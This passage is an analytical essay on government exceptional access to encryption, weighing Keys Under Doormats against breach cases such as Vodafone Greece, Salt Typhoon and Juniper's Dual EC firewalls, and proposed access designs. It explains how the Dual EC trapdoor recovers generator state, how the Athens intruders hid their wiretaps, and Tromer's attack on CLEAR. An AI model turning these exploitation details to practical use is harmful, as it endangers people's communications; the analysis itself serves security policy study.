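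These numbers are less reliable than they seem. The estimate of tens of thousands drew partly on the FBI's statement that it had about 7,500 phones it could not open. Monteiro's *Security Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that the bureau later cut that figure to between one and two thousand. Urgency also varies. The National Academies note that police trying to prevent a crime usually need information sooner than police collecting evidence afterwards. If a law allowed two weeks for each phone, the agent could split its key into shares and keep them offline, and much of this objection would no longer apply. The objection is strong against what officials asked for in 1997 and 2015, but not against everything they might ask for.

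### A locked phone

The second scenario in *Keys Under Doormats* is a locked phone that police have seized with a warrant. The phone encrypts its storage with a long random key, then encrypts that key with another derived from the owner's passcode and a number built into the hardware. Changing the passcode therefore requires re-encrypting only the random key, not the whole phone. To let police in, the phone would have to keep another copy of the random key that someone other than the owner could decrypt.

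If a phone's manufacturer holds the means to decrypt it, the manufacturer must recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies around the world and check that the agency actually has the phone, and has it lawfully. If police forces hold the means themselves, each phone needs their keys installed, and the manufacturer must know who supplied them and how to replace a stolen one. Police could avoid the network by posting the phone to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would still have to spend years guarding a key that opens every phone it has sold.

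Phones are nonetheless an easier case than messages, as Bellovin concedes in his slides. A thief with the access key would also need the phone, so the danger is limited to people whose phones leave their hands, such as a traveller at a border or, in the National Academies' example, someone who leaves a phone outside a secure meeting room. The concerns about forward secrecy and forged messages also do not apply, because both involve traffic between devices.

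A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton reached a similar view in 2019. In *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, Schneier, a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, sees the group's main contribution as the principle that a way into phones should not also be a way into communications. He also quotes its advice to break the dispute into parts and weigh each one separately. *Keys Under Doormats* considers access to phones and access to communications separately but rejects both in the same terms, and its case against phone access is the weaker.

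### Whose police get in

Abelson and colleagues suggest that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access, even though it is partly a matter of law and diplomacy. If Alice lives in the United States and Bob in China, both governments could demand a key to their conversation. Someone would have to decide whether each government may use its key alone or whether the two must agree.

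Giving police in several countries access also creates engineering problems. An app could encrypt each session key for the police of whichever countries the two users are in, but it would have to know where they are, and people can disguise their location. Criminals could get software from a country that does not take part. To stop them, a government would have to certify apps and block the rest. A key that the FBI installs in every phone sold in America would not give it access to the phones that visitors bring in, and those may matter most in a terrorism case. Installing keys at the border would invite other countries to do the same, and American travellers could find that foreign border guards had put spying software on their phones.

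Bellovin predicts that once one major country can get past encryption, every other country will want to. Preneel reports that in February 2025 Britain ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted cloud data of users worldwide. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption in Britain and challenged the order. Monteiro adds that senior American officials intervened, and that later news accounts described a second order covering only British citizens' data. Since two close allies could not easily agree on whose data one of them could read, an agreement that also satisfied Russia and China seems unlikely.

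The argument is weaker as a reason for any one country to forgo a mandate. As the National Academies observe, China can require access from companies that sell phones there whatever the United States decides. But without an American mandate, a company can still answer that it has no such key and would have to redesign its product to create one. If it had already built the mechanism to comply with American law, it could dispute only who may use it.

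### What follows and what is judgement

Some of these conclusions hold for any design. If officials want access to the past year's messages, a year of messages is at risk. Adding a second way into a system also cannot make it harder to break into, so the premises do establish that exceptional access raises the risk to users.

The engineering reasons do not establish how much risk exceptional access would add. Abelson and colleagues offered "qualitative judgments" of the costs in 1997, but they did not estimate how often thieves would succeed, either then or in 2015. In 1998 they expressly left the market and policymakers to weigh the benefits, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted escrow. In 2015 they went further and called the likely gains for police "at best minor and tactical", again without an estimate. MIT's *Recitation 25 — Keys Under Doormats*, a set of teaching notes for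 computer science students, calls the report "a policy paper, not a technical paper". That description is fair for the conclusions, but less so for the sections on forward secrecy and authenticated encryption.

Numbers on the other side are scarce too. The FBI told the National Academies committee that its laboratories had examined 6,814 mobile devices in the 2016 fiscal year. Of these, 2,095 had passcodes, and the bureau could not get into 885 of them, or 13 percent of all the devices examined. The bureau did not say what crimes those 885 devices concerned or whether investigators solved them another way. The committee found that supporters and critics of access disagreed about how much danger it would add, but did not resolve the disagreement. According to Nextgov's *No Easy Answers, Just More Questions in Major Encryption Report* (2018), the committee's main contribution was a list of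 questions for lawmakers to ask about any proposal.

A trial might have produced better numbers. In 1996 an earlier National Academies committee recommended that the government test escrow on a large scale before requiring it, but nobody has ever run such a test for communications.

Abelson and colleagues wanted officials to publish a detailed design first, and told legislators to reject any mandate that came without one. This is reasonable, because nobody can measure the risk of a system that has not been designed. But it also limits what the critics can claim. Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, opposes a mandate for now, yet writes in Communications of the ACM's *Encryption and Surveillance* that no one has shown that every useful form of access carries unacceptable risk. Cryptographers sometimes find that a goal is impossible in its most general form but achievable in a weaker,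 still useful one. *Keys Under Doormats* addresses the general form, in which police in many countries get fast, secret access to almost everything, because Abelson and colleagues understood the request that way.

"Unacceptable" is a judgement. Schneier (2019), in *Attorney General Barr and Encryption*, argues that as computers spread into every part of life, securing them against everyone matters more than police access, even if some investigations suffer. Someone could accept every engineering point above and still disagree, as Barr did.

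Monteiro also argues that if the only objection to exceptional access is that it makes people less secure, a government could compensate by tightening the law elsewhere. American police may wiretap a phone line only when investigating specified crimes, but with a warrant they may search a phone when investigating any crime. A law that introduced an access key could also restrict phone searches to serious crimes, and people might end up no less secure overall. Monteiro does not recommend this and thinks privacy has a value that the security argument leaves out.

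Limiting the number of searches would only partly reduce the security risk. With fewer requests, the agent could take more time over each and keep its key offline, and dishonest officials would have fewer chances to abuse the system. But the key would still exist, and a thief who stole it could open the same phones however rarely police had used it.

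## Access mechanisms that outsiders and insiders took over

No government has run key escrow for the general public long enough to learn how often thieves would steal the keys. The closest evidence comes from wiretap functions in telephone networks, lists of surveillance targets, and a random number generator with a hidden weakness. Intruders have compromised all three. If they got in through the access mechanism, whoever required it caused the breach. If they got in by an ordinary route and found the mechanism afterwards, it made the breach worse, perhaps only slightly or perhaps a great deal.

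### Vodafone Greece

The best-documented case is from Athens. In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened there, someone began tapping the mobile phones of about a hundred Vodafone customers, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

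Lawful wiretaps in Vodafone's Ericsson switches normally involved two programs. An intercept program copied a target's calls to a police line, and staff entered each court order in a management program. Each program kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare the lists and spot a tap that nobody had ordered. Vodafone received the intercept program in a general software upgrade in early 2003, but it had not bought the management program, which was optional. Its switches could therefore tap phones, but its staff had no list of approved taps to compare with the intercept program's list.

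The intruders installed their own software, about 6,500 lines of code, in three switches between 4 and 10 August and in a fourth in October. They patched 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch. Whenever a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch opened a second stream and sent a copy of the conversation to one of fourteen mobile phones that the intruders had registered.

They kept the list of targets in a part of the switch's memory hidden from the rest of the system, and they apparently altered the command that lists running programs so that theirs did not appear. They could also turn off the transaction log, and the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped, by typing a harmless command followed by six spaces. This let them give wiretap commands without leaving a trace.

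On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked text messages from another phone company. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Ericsson's engineers searched routine copies of the switch's memory and found two lists of phone numbers, then the intruders' software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal on 8 March, and shutting it down almost certainly warned the intruders. Vodafone also lost or destroyed access logs and visitors' books that might have identified them. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who the intruders were, or whether anyone inside the company had helped them.

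Abelson and colleagues write that the tapping lasted ten months. The timeline in *The Athens Affair* supports about seven, from 9 August, when the intruders began entering numbers to tap, to 4 March, when their phones went quiet. Even counting from June, when they opened the first phone accounts, gives only nine months.

The intruders used the intercept program, but nothing suggests that they got in through it. They already controlled the switches, and people who could write 6,500 lines of obscure code without the operators noticing could probably have written a call-copying function too, though that would have meant more work and more code to hide. The missing management program is often blamed for the long delay in finding them, but an audit might also have failed, because they had tampered with the commands an auditor would have used.

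It is also unclear whether a mandate was at fault. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after the order to remove the software, and Vodafone had not bought the full wiretap product. Ericsson presumably put the intercept program in its standard upgrade because it sold the same software in countries that require wiretap functions. If so, one country's mandate can leave a weakness in another country's networks. Bellovin's *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) concludes from the case that built-in wiretap functions are themselves a risk, and that good procedures and logs matter a great deal, including logs kept for purposes other than security.

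### Insiders in Italy, and a list at Google

According to Abelson and colleagues, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, business leaders, judges and journalists. The motive seems to have been money. The wiretapping affected about sixty times as many people as the Athens case and lasted far longer.

This is the strongest support in the record for the third premise, that any holder of access has staff who might abuse it. It is weaker evidence about mandates, because Abelson and colleagues give few technical details, and telephone engineers have considerable control over their own network even without special functions for the police. The access mechanism was the whole problem if the insiders used those functions, but it may have made little difference if they used their ordinary powers as engineers.

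Chinese hackers broke into Google's network in an attack that the company disclosed in January 2010. Abelson and colleagues write that the hackers got into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to gather counterintelligence. A foreign agency that finds one of its spies in such a database knows to call that person home.

But the database only recorded orders that Google had received and did not let the hackers tap anyone. Any company that answers court orders has to keep such a record, so Google would probably have had one even without an access mandate. The case does show that information about surveillance attracts skilled thieves, and an escrow agent's files would attract them too.

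Abelson and colleagues also mention security flaws in wiretapping equipment that nobody is known to have attacked. An IBM researcher reported in 2010 that a Cisco design for wiretapping internet traffic was insecure. The design had been public for several years by then, and several European carriers had installed insecure versions. The NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap rules and found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted.

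The NSA's result deserves more attention than it gets, because it covers a whole batch of products, while the other cases are known only because something went wrong. But it lacks a comparison with switches that have no wiretap functions. Telephone switches are old and complicated, and the NSA might have found problems in every one of those too.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of hackers that US officials say works for the Chinese state. According to TechTarget, the Wall Street Journal first reported in September 2024 that the US government was investigating the group's break-ins at American telecommunications companies. The next month, the Journal reported that the hackers might have gained and kept access to the systems those companies use to carry out wiretap orders.

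In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed some of this in a joint statement, quoted by SecureWorld (2024). They said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records, as well as some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The last category covers information about wiretaps, but the agencies did not say there that the hackers got into the wiretap systems.

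A few weeks later, at a press briefing on 3 December, a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the systems that carriers run to comply with CALEA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Those systems handle certain foreign intelligence orders as well as criminal ones. The official, who spoke on condition of anonymity, would not say which intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

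In August 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners published an advisory on Chinese state hackers who seek long-term access to networks worldwide (CISA, 2025). The agencies based it on investigations up to July of that year and said the activity overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon.

Press reports add much of the detail about Salt Typhoon. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (April 2025) reported that the group had hacked at least nine American carriers and dozens abroad, and had breached the wiretap systems of several American firms. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) put the total at hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter. Early congressional documents were more cautious. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the group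 "may have infiltrated" a wiretap system, and letters from a House committee described wiretap requests as "potentially accessed".

The Record reports that the hackers also intercepted audio and text messages in some cases, and that they targeted officials from both presidential campaigns. The intruders in Athens used wiretap equipment to intercept calls, but no official has said publicly that these hackers did. They may have done the same, or they may have taken lists of targets from the carriers' wiretap systems and intercepted the calls elsewhere in the network.

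The hackers kept their access for "months or longer", according to SecureWorld. SC Media reports that T-Mobile's security staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity and traced it to a system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. The security chief and three colleagues then physically cut the system's cable. T-Mobile largely escaped the damage that other carriers suffered. Many of the systems that the hackers breached elsewhere did not keep proper logs, according to Nextgov/FCW, so it is hard to know when the hackers arrived or what they took.

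### Through the wiretap system, or to it

The FBI official also said that forensic analysis at two victims showed the hackers had been exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The wiretap systems were therefore not necessarily the entry point in every case.

Several other accounts describe ordinary break-ins. On the day of the briefing, agencies published security guidance focused on Cisco network equipment, in which they told carriers to use stronger passwords and turn off Telnet, an old and insecure way of controlling machines remotely. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* names a flaw, catalogued in 2018, in Cisco's Smart Install feature, and adds that the hackers used passwords stolen elsewhere.

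*Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) covers a bipartisan congressional report that suggests another route into US networks. Three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the country, and the report ties these to the hack. None of these routes depends on wiretap functions.

In June 2022, two years before news of the Salt Typhoon hack broke, a consultant's report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. Some were in SS7, the old protocol that phone companies use to route calls between them. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that CISA had commissioned the report and withheld it for four years. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in. Senator Ron Wyden, who pressed for the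 report's release, believes that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks.

Opponents of exceptional access initially gave the wiretap systems a larger role in the hack. In October 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) wrote that the hack "took advantage of" systems built for law enforcement, and blamed CALEA. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, inferred from the Journal's wording that the hackers might have attacked intermediary companies that handle wiretap requests for the carriers. Both were reacting to the first news reports, and later evidence supports neither reading.

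The public evidence therefore supports the claim that CALEA made the breach worse at some carriers, but not that CALEA caused it. That could change, because the FBI has described its forensic findings for only two of at least nine U.S. victims, and the official's wording does not rule out that the attackers entered some carriers through the wiretap system.

The additional harm from CALEA is harder to judge. Telephone companies received wiretap orders long before 1994 and must have kept some record of them. But someone used to attach each tap to a line by hand, and an intruder could not reach it from another country. Modern carriers manage their taps remotely through computers on their networks. A foreign agency that gets into those computers can learn, without tapping anyone, which of its people the FBI has found. Carriers could reduce this risk by isolating their wiretap systems better,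 and a mandate could require them to do so.

A wiretap port can copy only what the network carries, so hackers who copied an end-to-end encrypted message in the breach got scrambled text. Fortune (2024) reports that after the breach, US officials urged telecommunications companies to encrypt more. Abelson and colleagues had argued in 2015 that earlier wiretap breaches would have been worse if key escrow had been widespread. This is right if the intruders could also have reached the escrow keys, but breaking into nine carriers would not have been enough if an escrow agent had kept the keys securely elsewhere.

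In December 2024, officials could not say that they had removed the hackers, and the group is still active. In November 2026, Microsoft reported that Salt Typhoon was among several groups that had used Artex, an open-source AI tool originally built for cyber defence. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), Microsoft said that Artex can take an attacker from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access in minutes, depending on its configuration and the target's defences. Defenders who need months to find an intruder will struggle to keep such a fast attacker out of a wiretap system.

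### The FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its networks. Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* identifies the network, based on other press reports, as the Digital Collection System Network, which connects to the bureau's wiretaps and other surveillance tools. The network is unclassified but holds sensitive information from investigations.

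A breach of an FBI system exposed the phone numbers of people the bureau was monitoring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The system stores data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a target calls and who calls the target, but not what they say. Although a phone number does not always identify a person, a foreign agency could check the list for its own agents' numbers, then warn the agents it found or cut them off.

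On 23 March, the Justice Department decided that the breach was a "major incident", which a 2014 law on government computer security defines as one that is likely to harm national security or other US interests, or that exposes a large amount of personal information. The department's notices to Congress, described in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), did not name a culprit. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’* says the FBI described the techniques as consistent with Salt Typhoon's. This claim should count for little, because the FBI's public statement contains no such description and the article is a secondary account written with the help of AI tools.

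According to an early notice, the hackers got past the FBI's security controls by using the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider, one of the bureau's vendors. The notices, as reported, don't establish whether the provider's connection existed to deliver wiretap data to the FBI or was simply an internet connection the bureau had bought. If it existed to deliver wiretap data, the hackers got in through the access mechanism itself, which would be the first known case of its kind. Otherwise, the breach was an ordinary attack through a supplier.

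Either way, the case is evidence against one reply to the third premise, which is that the danger of a stolen key would be small if the government looked after it. The FBI knew that foreign agencies wanted this information and had spent more than a year investigating how hackers had taken similar information from carriers, but it still lost some of its own. However, no one has said that whoever took it also gained the ability to tap phones. Pen register data would also exist without CALEA, because police who collect it have to keep it somewhere.

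News reports in December 2026 described another FBI breach, which officials also attributed to hackers linked to China. IANS identifies the breached system as the National Crime Information Center, a crime database, so the breach is not further evidence about wiretap systems.

### Dual EC and the Juniper firewalls

A weakened algorithm is built into every copy of a product, and anyone who knows its secret can exploit it without first breaking into a network, as the intruders described above had to. The clearest real example is Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA promoted. NIST included it in a 2006 standard as one of several generators that developers could choose, and no law ever required its use.

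Its constants P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding P to itself s times gives a point called sP. A computer can compute sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP when s is large.

The generator keeps a secret number s, its internal state. At each step it computes

output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

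where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. Someone who sees the output can work out the point sQ, but cannot get from there to s, so the next state should remain secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a number d and then set P = dQ. In that case

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The holder of d multiplies the point behind a single output by d. The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state, which determines every later output. Knowing a number e with Q = eP is equally useful, because d is easy to calculate from e.

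The generator drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, so the holder of d has to try up to 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and check each one against the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that someone might hold such a d. They could not tell whether anyone did, because constants chosen this way look like any others. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC soon afterwards.

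By then someone had already turned Dual EC to their own use. Juniper Networks made NetScreen firewalls, which organisations used to encrypt traffic between their offices. From 2008 the firewalls' software included Dual EC. Juniper had replaced the standard Q with one of its own, and said that it passed the output through a second generator, which would have made d useless. When Stephen Checkoway and other researchers examined the software, they found that a programming error made it skip the second generator. The firewalls were sending raw Dual EC output in the opening messages of encrypted connections, where anyone monitoring the traffic could read it.

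In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Juniper's Q with their own. The firewalls kept working normally. If the intruders chose their Q so that they knew the matching d, they could record a connection's opening messages, calculate the generator's next state, predict the secret number the firewall would use to derive the session key, and decrypt everything that followed. Juniper found the change in a code review and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after first shipping it to customers. Nobody has publicly established how much traffic the intruders read.

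This directly demonstrates the fourth premise, because the same mathematics works for whoever holds d. But the intruders first had to break into Juniper by some other means, and with control of the source code they could have planted a different weakness. Dual EC made theirs much easier to hide, because they only had to replace one unexplained constant with another, and a reviewer would have found it hard to tell that anything was wrong.

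No law required anyone to use Dual EC, though there may have been some pressure to do so. The journalist Jordan Robertson reported in 2021, citing former Juniper employees, that the Pentagon had tied certain contracts to the use of Dual EC. The government had similarly hoped to spread the Clipper chip through its own purchases.

Export-grade ciphers left over from 1990s rules had a wider effect. When researchers announced the FREAK attack in March 2015, about 37 percent of encrypted websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to it. Logjam, a similar attack announced that May, worked against about 8 percent of the million most popular websites.

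### Breaches without a denominator

In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote of "a small but troubling number of cases", and the number is still small. Estimating the risk from these cases would require knowing how many access systems exist and how long each has run without trouble. Nobody has published those figures. Thousands of wiretap systems may have operated for decades without an intruder, and newspapers would not have reported that.

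Suppose that 1,000 American carriers, an invented number, have each run a wiretap system for thirty years, for a total of 30,000 system-years. If all nine American carriers in the 2025 count had lost control of their wiretap systems, which is more than anyone has reported, the rate would be one breach in about 3,300 system-years. Across 1,000 carriers, that would mean a breach about every three years, even though an official could reasonably call the rate a good record.

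The known cases are also an undercount. The Athens intruders might have continued for years if they hadn't botched their own update, and companies and governments have reasons to keep quiet about breaches of surveillance systems. If nine breaches in ten went unnoticed, the rate in the same example would be ten times as high, or about three breaches a year. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these figures, so any argument for or against a mandate that depends on one of them is weak.

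An average rate is also misleading here because carriers with similar equipment tend to fail together, like key holders who all run the same software. A single group broke into at least nine carriers in one campaign. In early 2024, the public record of American carriers showed very little cause for concern.

Defenders of exceptional access can fairly point out that ordinary flaws cause most breaches. Abelson and colleagues themselves list the theft of 45 million card records from the retailer T.J. Maxx, the compromise of another 100 million cards at Heartland Payment Systems, and the loss of personal details of 80 million people at the health insurer Anthem. None of these involved exceptional access. Removing every wiretap port in America would also not have kept Salt Typhoon out of the carriers' networks or stopped it from taking call records.

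But intruders get into large networks through ordinary flaws so often that anyone who builds an access mechanism into such a network should expect that an intruder will eventually be able to reach it. The damage then depends on how well the mechanism is separated from everything else and how much an intruder can do with it. Intruders who reached such mechanisms got the prime minister's calls in Athens and a list of names at Google.

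Governments could supply some of the missing numbers. The US courts already publish an annual count of wiretaps, including how often investigators encountered encryption. Governments could similarly publish how many wiretap systems are in operation, how many of them have been independently audited, and how many of those audited showed signs of intrusion. Both sides would learn more from these figures than from more isolated cases.

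## Designs meant to give access without weakening everyone

*Keys Under Doormats* called for a design detailed enough to criticise, and from 2018 several people supplied one. Most accepted that an intruder may eventually reach any access mechanism, and tried to limit what the intruder could do with it.

### Unlocking a phone that police already have

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, designed a scheme called CLEAR for locked phones. It became widely known in 2018. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*, describe roughly how it works:

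1. The phone encrypts its storage key with a public key that belongs to the phone's maker, and keeps the result outside the encrypted storage.
2. Police who have the phone and a court order make it display this encrypted key as a QR code.
3. They send the code to the maker, which decrypts it, presumably inside a tamper-resistant device that never reveals the maker's private key.
4. Police enter the answer and the phone unlocks. From then on nothing can change its memory, which preserves the evidence but ruins the phone.

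The phone's maker guards one private key instead of a database of millions of keys, and a thief who steals that key still needs the phone. Border guards could not easily search a phone in secret and hand it back, because the phone would no longer work after being unlocked this way.

The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw in Ray Ozzie's CLEAR protocol as soon as he saw it presented, though experts who had discussed the design with Ozzie earlier had missed the flaw. In the attack described in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (Tromer, 2018), a criminal has stolen Alice's phone but cannot unlock it. He makes it display its QR code, programs a second phone to show the same code, and leaves the second phone where police will collect it, such as a staged crime scene. Police get a warrant, send the code to the phone's maker, and enter the maker's reply into the planted phone,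 which transmits it to the criminal. He types it into Alice's phone and reads everything on it. The planted phone can show police fake contents, so they notice nothing wrong.

Unlike the Clipper chip's known flaws, this one would let a thief get someone's data even if every official followed the rules. The thief would have to stage a new crime for each victim, so the attack suits someone after company secrets or cryptocurrency rather than a mass thief. Tromer thought that better authentication, combined with tamper-resistant hardware or precise timing of the phone's replies, might prevent it, but would make the system more expensive and fragile. He pointed out that forensic examiners normally avoid switching on a suspect's computer. They copy its storage and study the copy on a machine they trust, whereas CLEAR relies on the suspect's phone to follow the protocol.

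Bellovin and colleagues judged CLEAR by the National Academies' list of questions, which covers effectiveness, security, civil liberties, commerce, cost, existing law and other countries. A suspect could defeat CLEAR with an app that adds its own encryption. Other countries would probably demand unlocking centres on their own soil, and each centre would be another place to steal keys. But Bellovin and colleagues called the design a sketch, with too little detail to answer most of the questions. The lack of detail is a good reason not to legislate on the basis of CLEAR, but it does not show that a finished version would fail. They allow that one might work, though they don't find it plausible.

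*Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (Savage, 2018) proposes a more cautious design, in which the phone writes a copy of its passcode to a component that ordinary software can write to but not read. Police can recover the passcode only after they have had the phone in their possession for an extended period, and the maker must authorise access to that particular phone. According to Monteiro, the phone would also display a notice when it starts up, so that its owner learns about the attempt.

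The waiting period stops someone who borrows a phone for an hour, and it makes mass searches impractical because police would have to store every phone they wanted to search. It does little against a thief who never means to return the phone, so protection against him depends on the maker's authorisation. The delay also means the maker doesn't have to respond quickly, so it could keep its keys offline.

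Both Ozzie and Savage compare the maker's task to guarding the keys that sign software updates, which phone makers already do. One objection is that the two kinds of key are not used equally often. The National Academies study pointed out another difference, which is that a stolen unlocking key opens a phone at once, while a stolen signing key only lets a thief attempt an attack. Mayank Varia, a cryptographer at Boston University, suggested handling unlocking requests on the same schedule as updates, which Monteiro thinks would make the objection about frequency much weaker. Savage also proposed requiring several people to approve each use of the key. He outlined defences against Tromer's attack but did not build them into a complete protocol.

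A 2020 design by Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, "judge, jury and encryptioner", takes the maker out of the decision. As Monteiro describes it, a set number of custodians, such as courts, companies and universities, must jointly issue an unlock request. The system then picks other people's devices at random, and police must find those devices in person to get approval. The process would be deliberately slow and laborious, because the designers want each search to have a "social cost". They admit that the protection fails if police secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the people chosen.

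### Where the expert groups found room for agreement

The National Academies committee and the Carnegie working group both treated access to phones in police custody as an easier problem than access to messages, because message access usually has to work remotely.

The Carnegie group included a former general counsel of the FBI and former deputy directors of the CIA and NSA. It also included Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, two authors of *Keys Under Doormats*. For communications, the group found no approach that seemed reasonably promising. It thought access to data stored on phones deserved more discussion, and set out eight principles for judging proposals. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, quote all eight. Three of them are especially demanding:

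- **Specificity:** the means of opening one phone must be useful only for that phone, so there can be no master key.
- **Focus:** the mechanism must not appreciably reduce security for the general public.
- **Auditability:** each use must leave a record, and the phone's owner must eventually find out.

CLEAR does badly on specificity, because the maker's private key works on every phone it has sold. Savage's separate authorisations come closer to meeting that test. The group agreed on which problem to study first and how to judge an answer, but it did not endorse a design. Monteiro reports that researchers with quite different views of exceptional access, including Savage, agree that no proposal is ready for billions of phones.

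Some critics object even to research on these designs. They say it takes effort away from improving security and lets officials claim that experts are divided. Barr cited Ozzie's design this way in a 2019 speech defending his position. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler reply that more research would also help people argue against bad proposals.

### A silent participant in the chat

The best-known official design for access to messages came from Levy and Robinson (2018), two senior technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, they conceded a good deal to critics, saying that police could not expect access every time and calling a global escrow system run by governments "catastrophically dumb". They wanted an employee of the service provider to take part in every authorised request, which would limit how often police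 could use the system.

One proposal would add police to the conversation. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone gets Bob's public key from the provider's server. If police had a warrant, the provider would also send her phone a key belonging to them. Her phone would then encrypt each message end-to-end for both Bob and the police, and the app would hide the notice that normally appears when someone joins.

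Unlike escrow, this method leaves forward secrecy intact, because police who join on Tuesday cannot use it to decrypt Monday's traffic.

Opponents called the design the "ghost" proposal. *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019) introduced a reply from 47 signatories, including 23 civil society organisations. Its main objection concerns authentication, which assures Alice that she is writing to Bob and nobody else. Signal and WhatsApp let two people compare a string of digits computed from their public keys. If someone substitutes a key, the digits change. To hide a police participant, the provider would have to alter the encryption or make the app mislead its users.

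Levy and Robinson's best defence is that providers can already harm their users. The signatories partly agree, saying that users must trust the provider to hand out the right keys. But an intruder who controls the server today risks setting off a warning on someone's phone. If every copy of the app contained code for suppressing the warning, the intruder could try to use that code too. Levy and Robinson wrote that only the target's phone, and perhaps those of the target's contacts, would hide the warning. The signatories answered that everyone's software would have to change, so a mistake in it could endanger all users.

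The signatories also doubted that internal rules would prevent abuse. A former police officer in the United States discovered that 104 officers from 18 agencies had looked up her driving licence record 425 times. That was an ordinary database, not a messaging app, but it is good evidence that authorised staff misuse access when it is easy. The signatories' prediction that users would permanently lose trust in an app with such a function is a guess, however. They cite a mistaken 2017 newspaper report of a back door in WhatsApp, which alarmed users until cryptographers corrected it.

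### Decryption that costs a fortune, or leaves a public record

In 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed attaching a mathematical puzzle to each message. Anyone who solved the puzzle could recover that message's key, so nobody would hold a key for exceptional access. They compared the design to a car's crumple zone, which gives way in a controlled manner. Part of the puzzle resembles the computation behind Bitcoin, which let them estimate the cost of solving it.

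Before solving any individual puzzle, an agency would have to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle, at a cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Each message would then cost between a thousand and a million dollars. If G is the entry cost and c the cost per message, reading n messages costs

G + n × c.

With a fixed cost G of $500 million and a cost c of $10,000 per message, reading a thousand messages would cost $510 million and reading a billion would cost about $10 trillion, so a government could afford to read a few important conversations but not everyone's.

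This is an elegant way to prevent mass surveillance without relying on anyone's honesty. But the puzzle can be solved without a warrant, and it leaves no public record. A hostile foreign intelligence agency could afford the entry cost as easily as the FBI, while a local police force could not. Monteiro reports that Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, also doubt that the scheme would satisfy the authorities.

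Falling computer prices are a further problem. Varia told Route Fifty in *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018) that the gatekeeper puzzle should change about every one or two years and should remain too hard for other organisations for a few years afterwards. Replacing the puzzle would not protect messages already recorded. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a message that initially cost $10,000 to read would cost about $310 after ten years.

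In a 2021 paper, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer proposed ARLEAS, a system in which the sender's app encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can decrypt their version only with a judge's authorisation and proof that they have published information about the interception in a ledger that anyone can inspect. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* aims to make the master key mathematically unusable if the warrant breaks the rules or the audit trail is missing.

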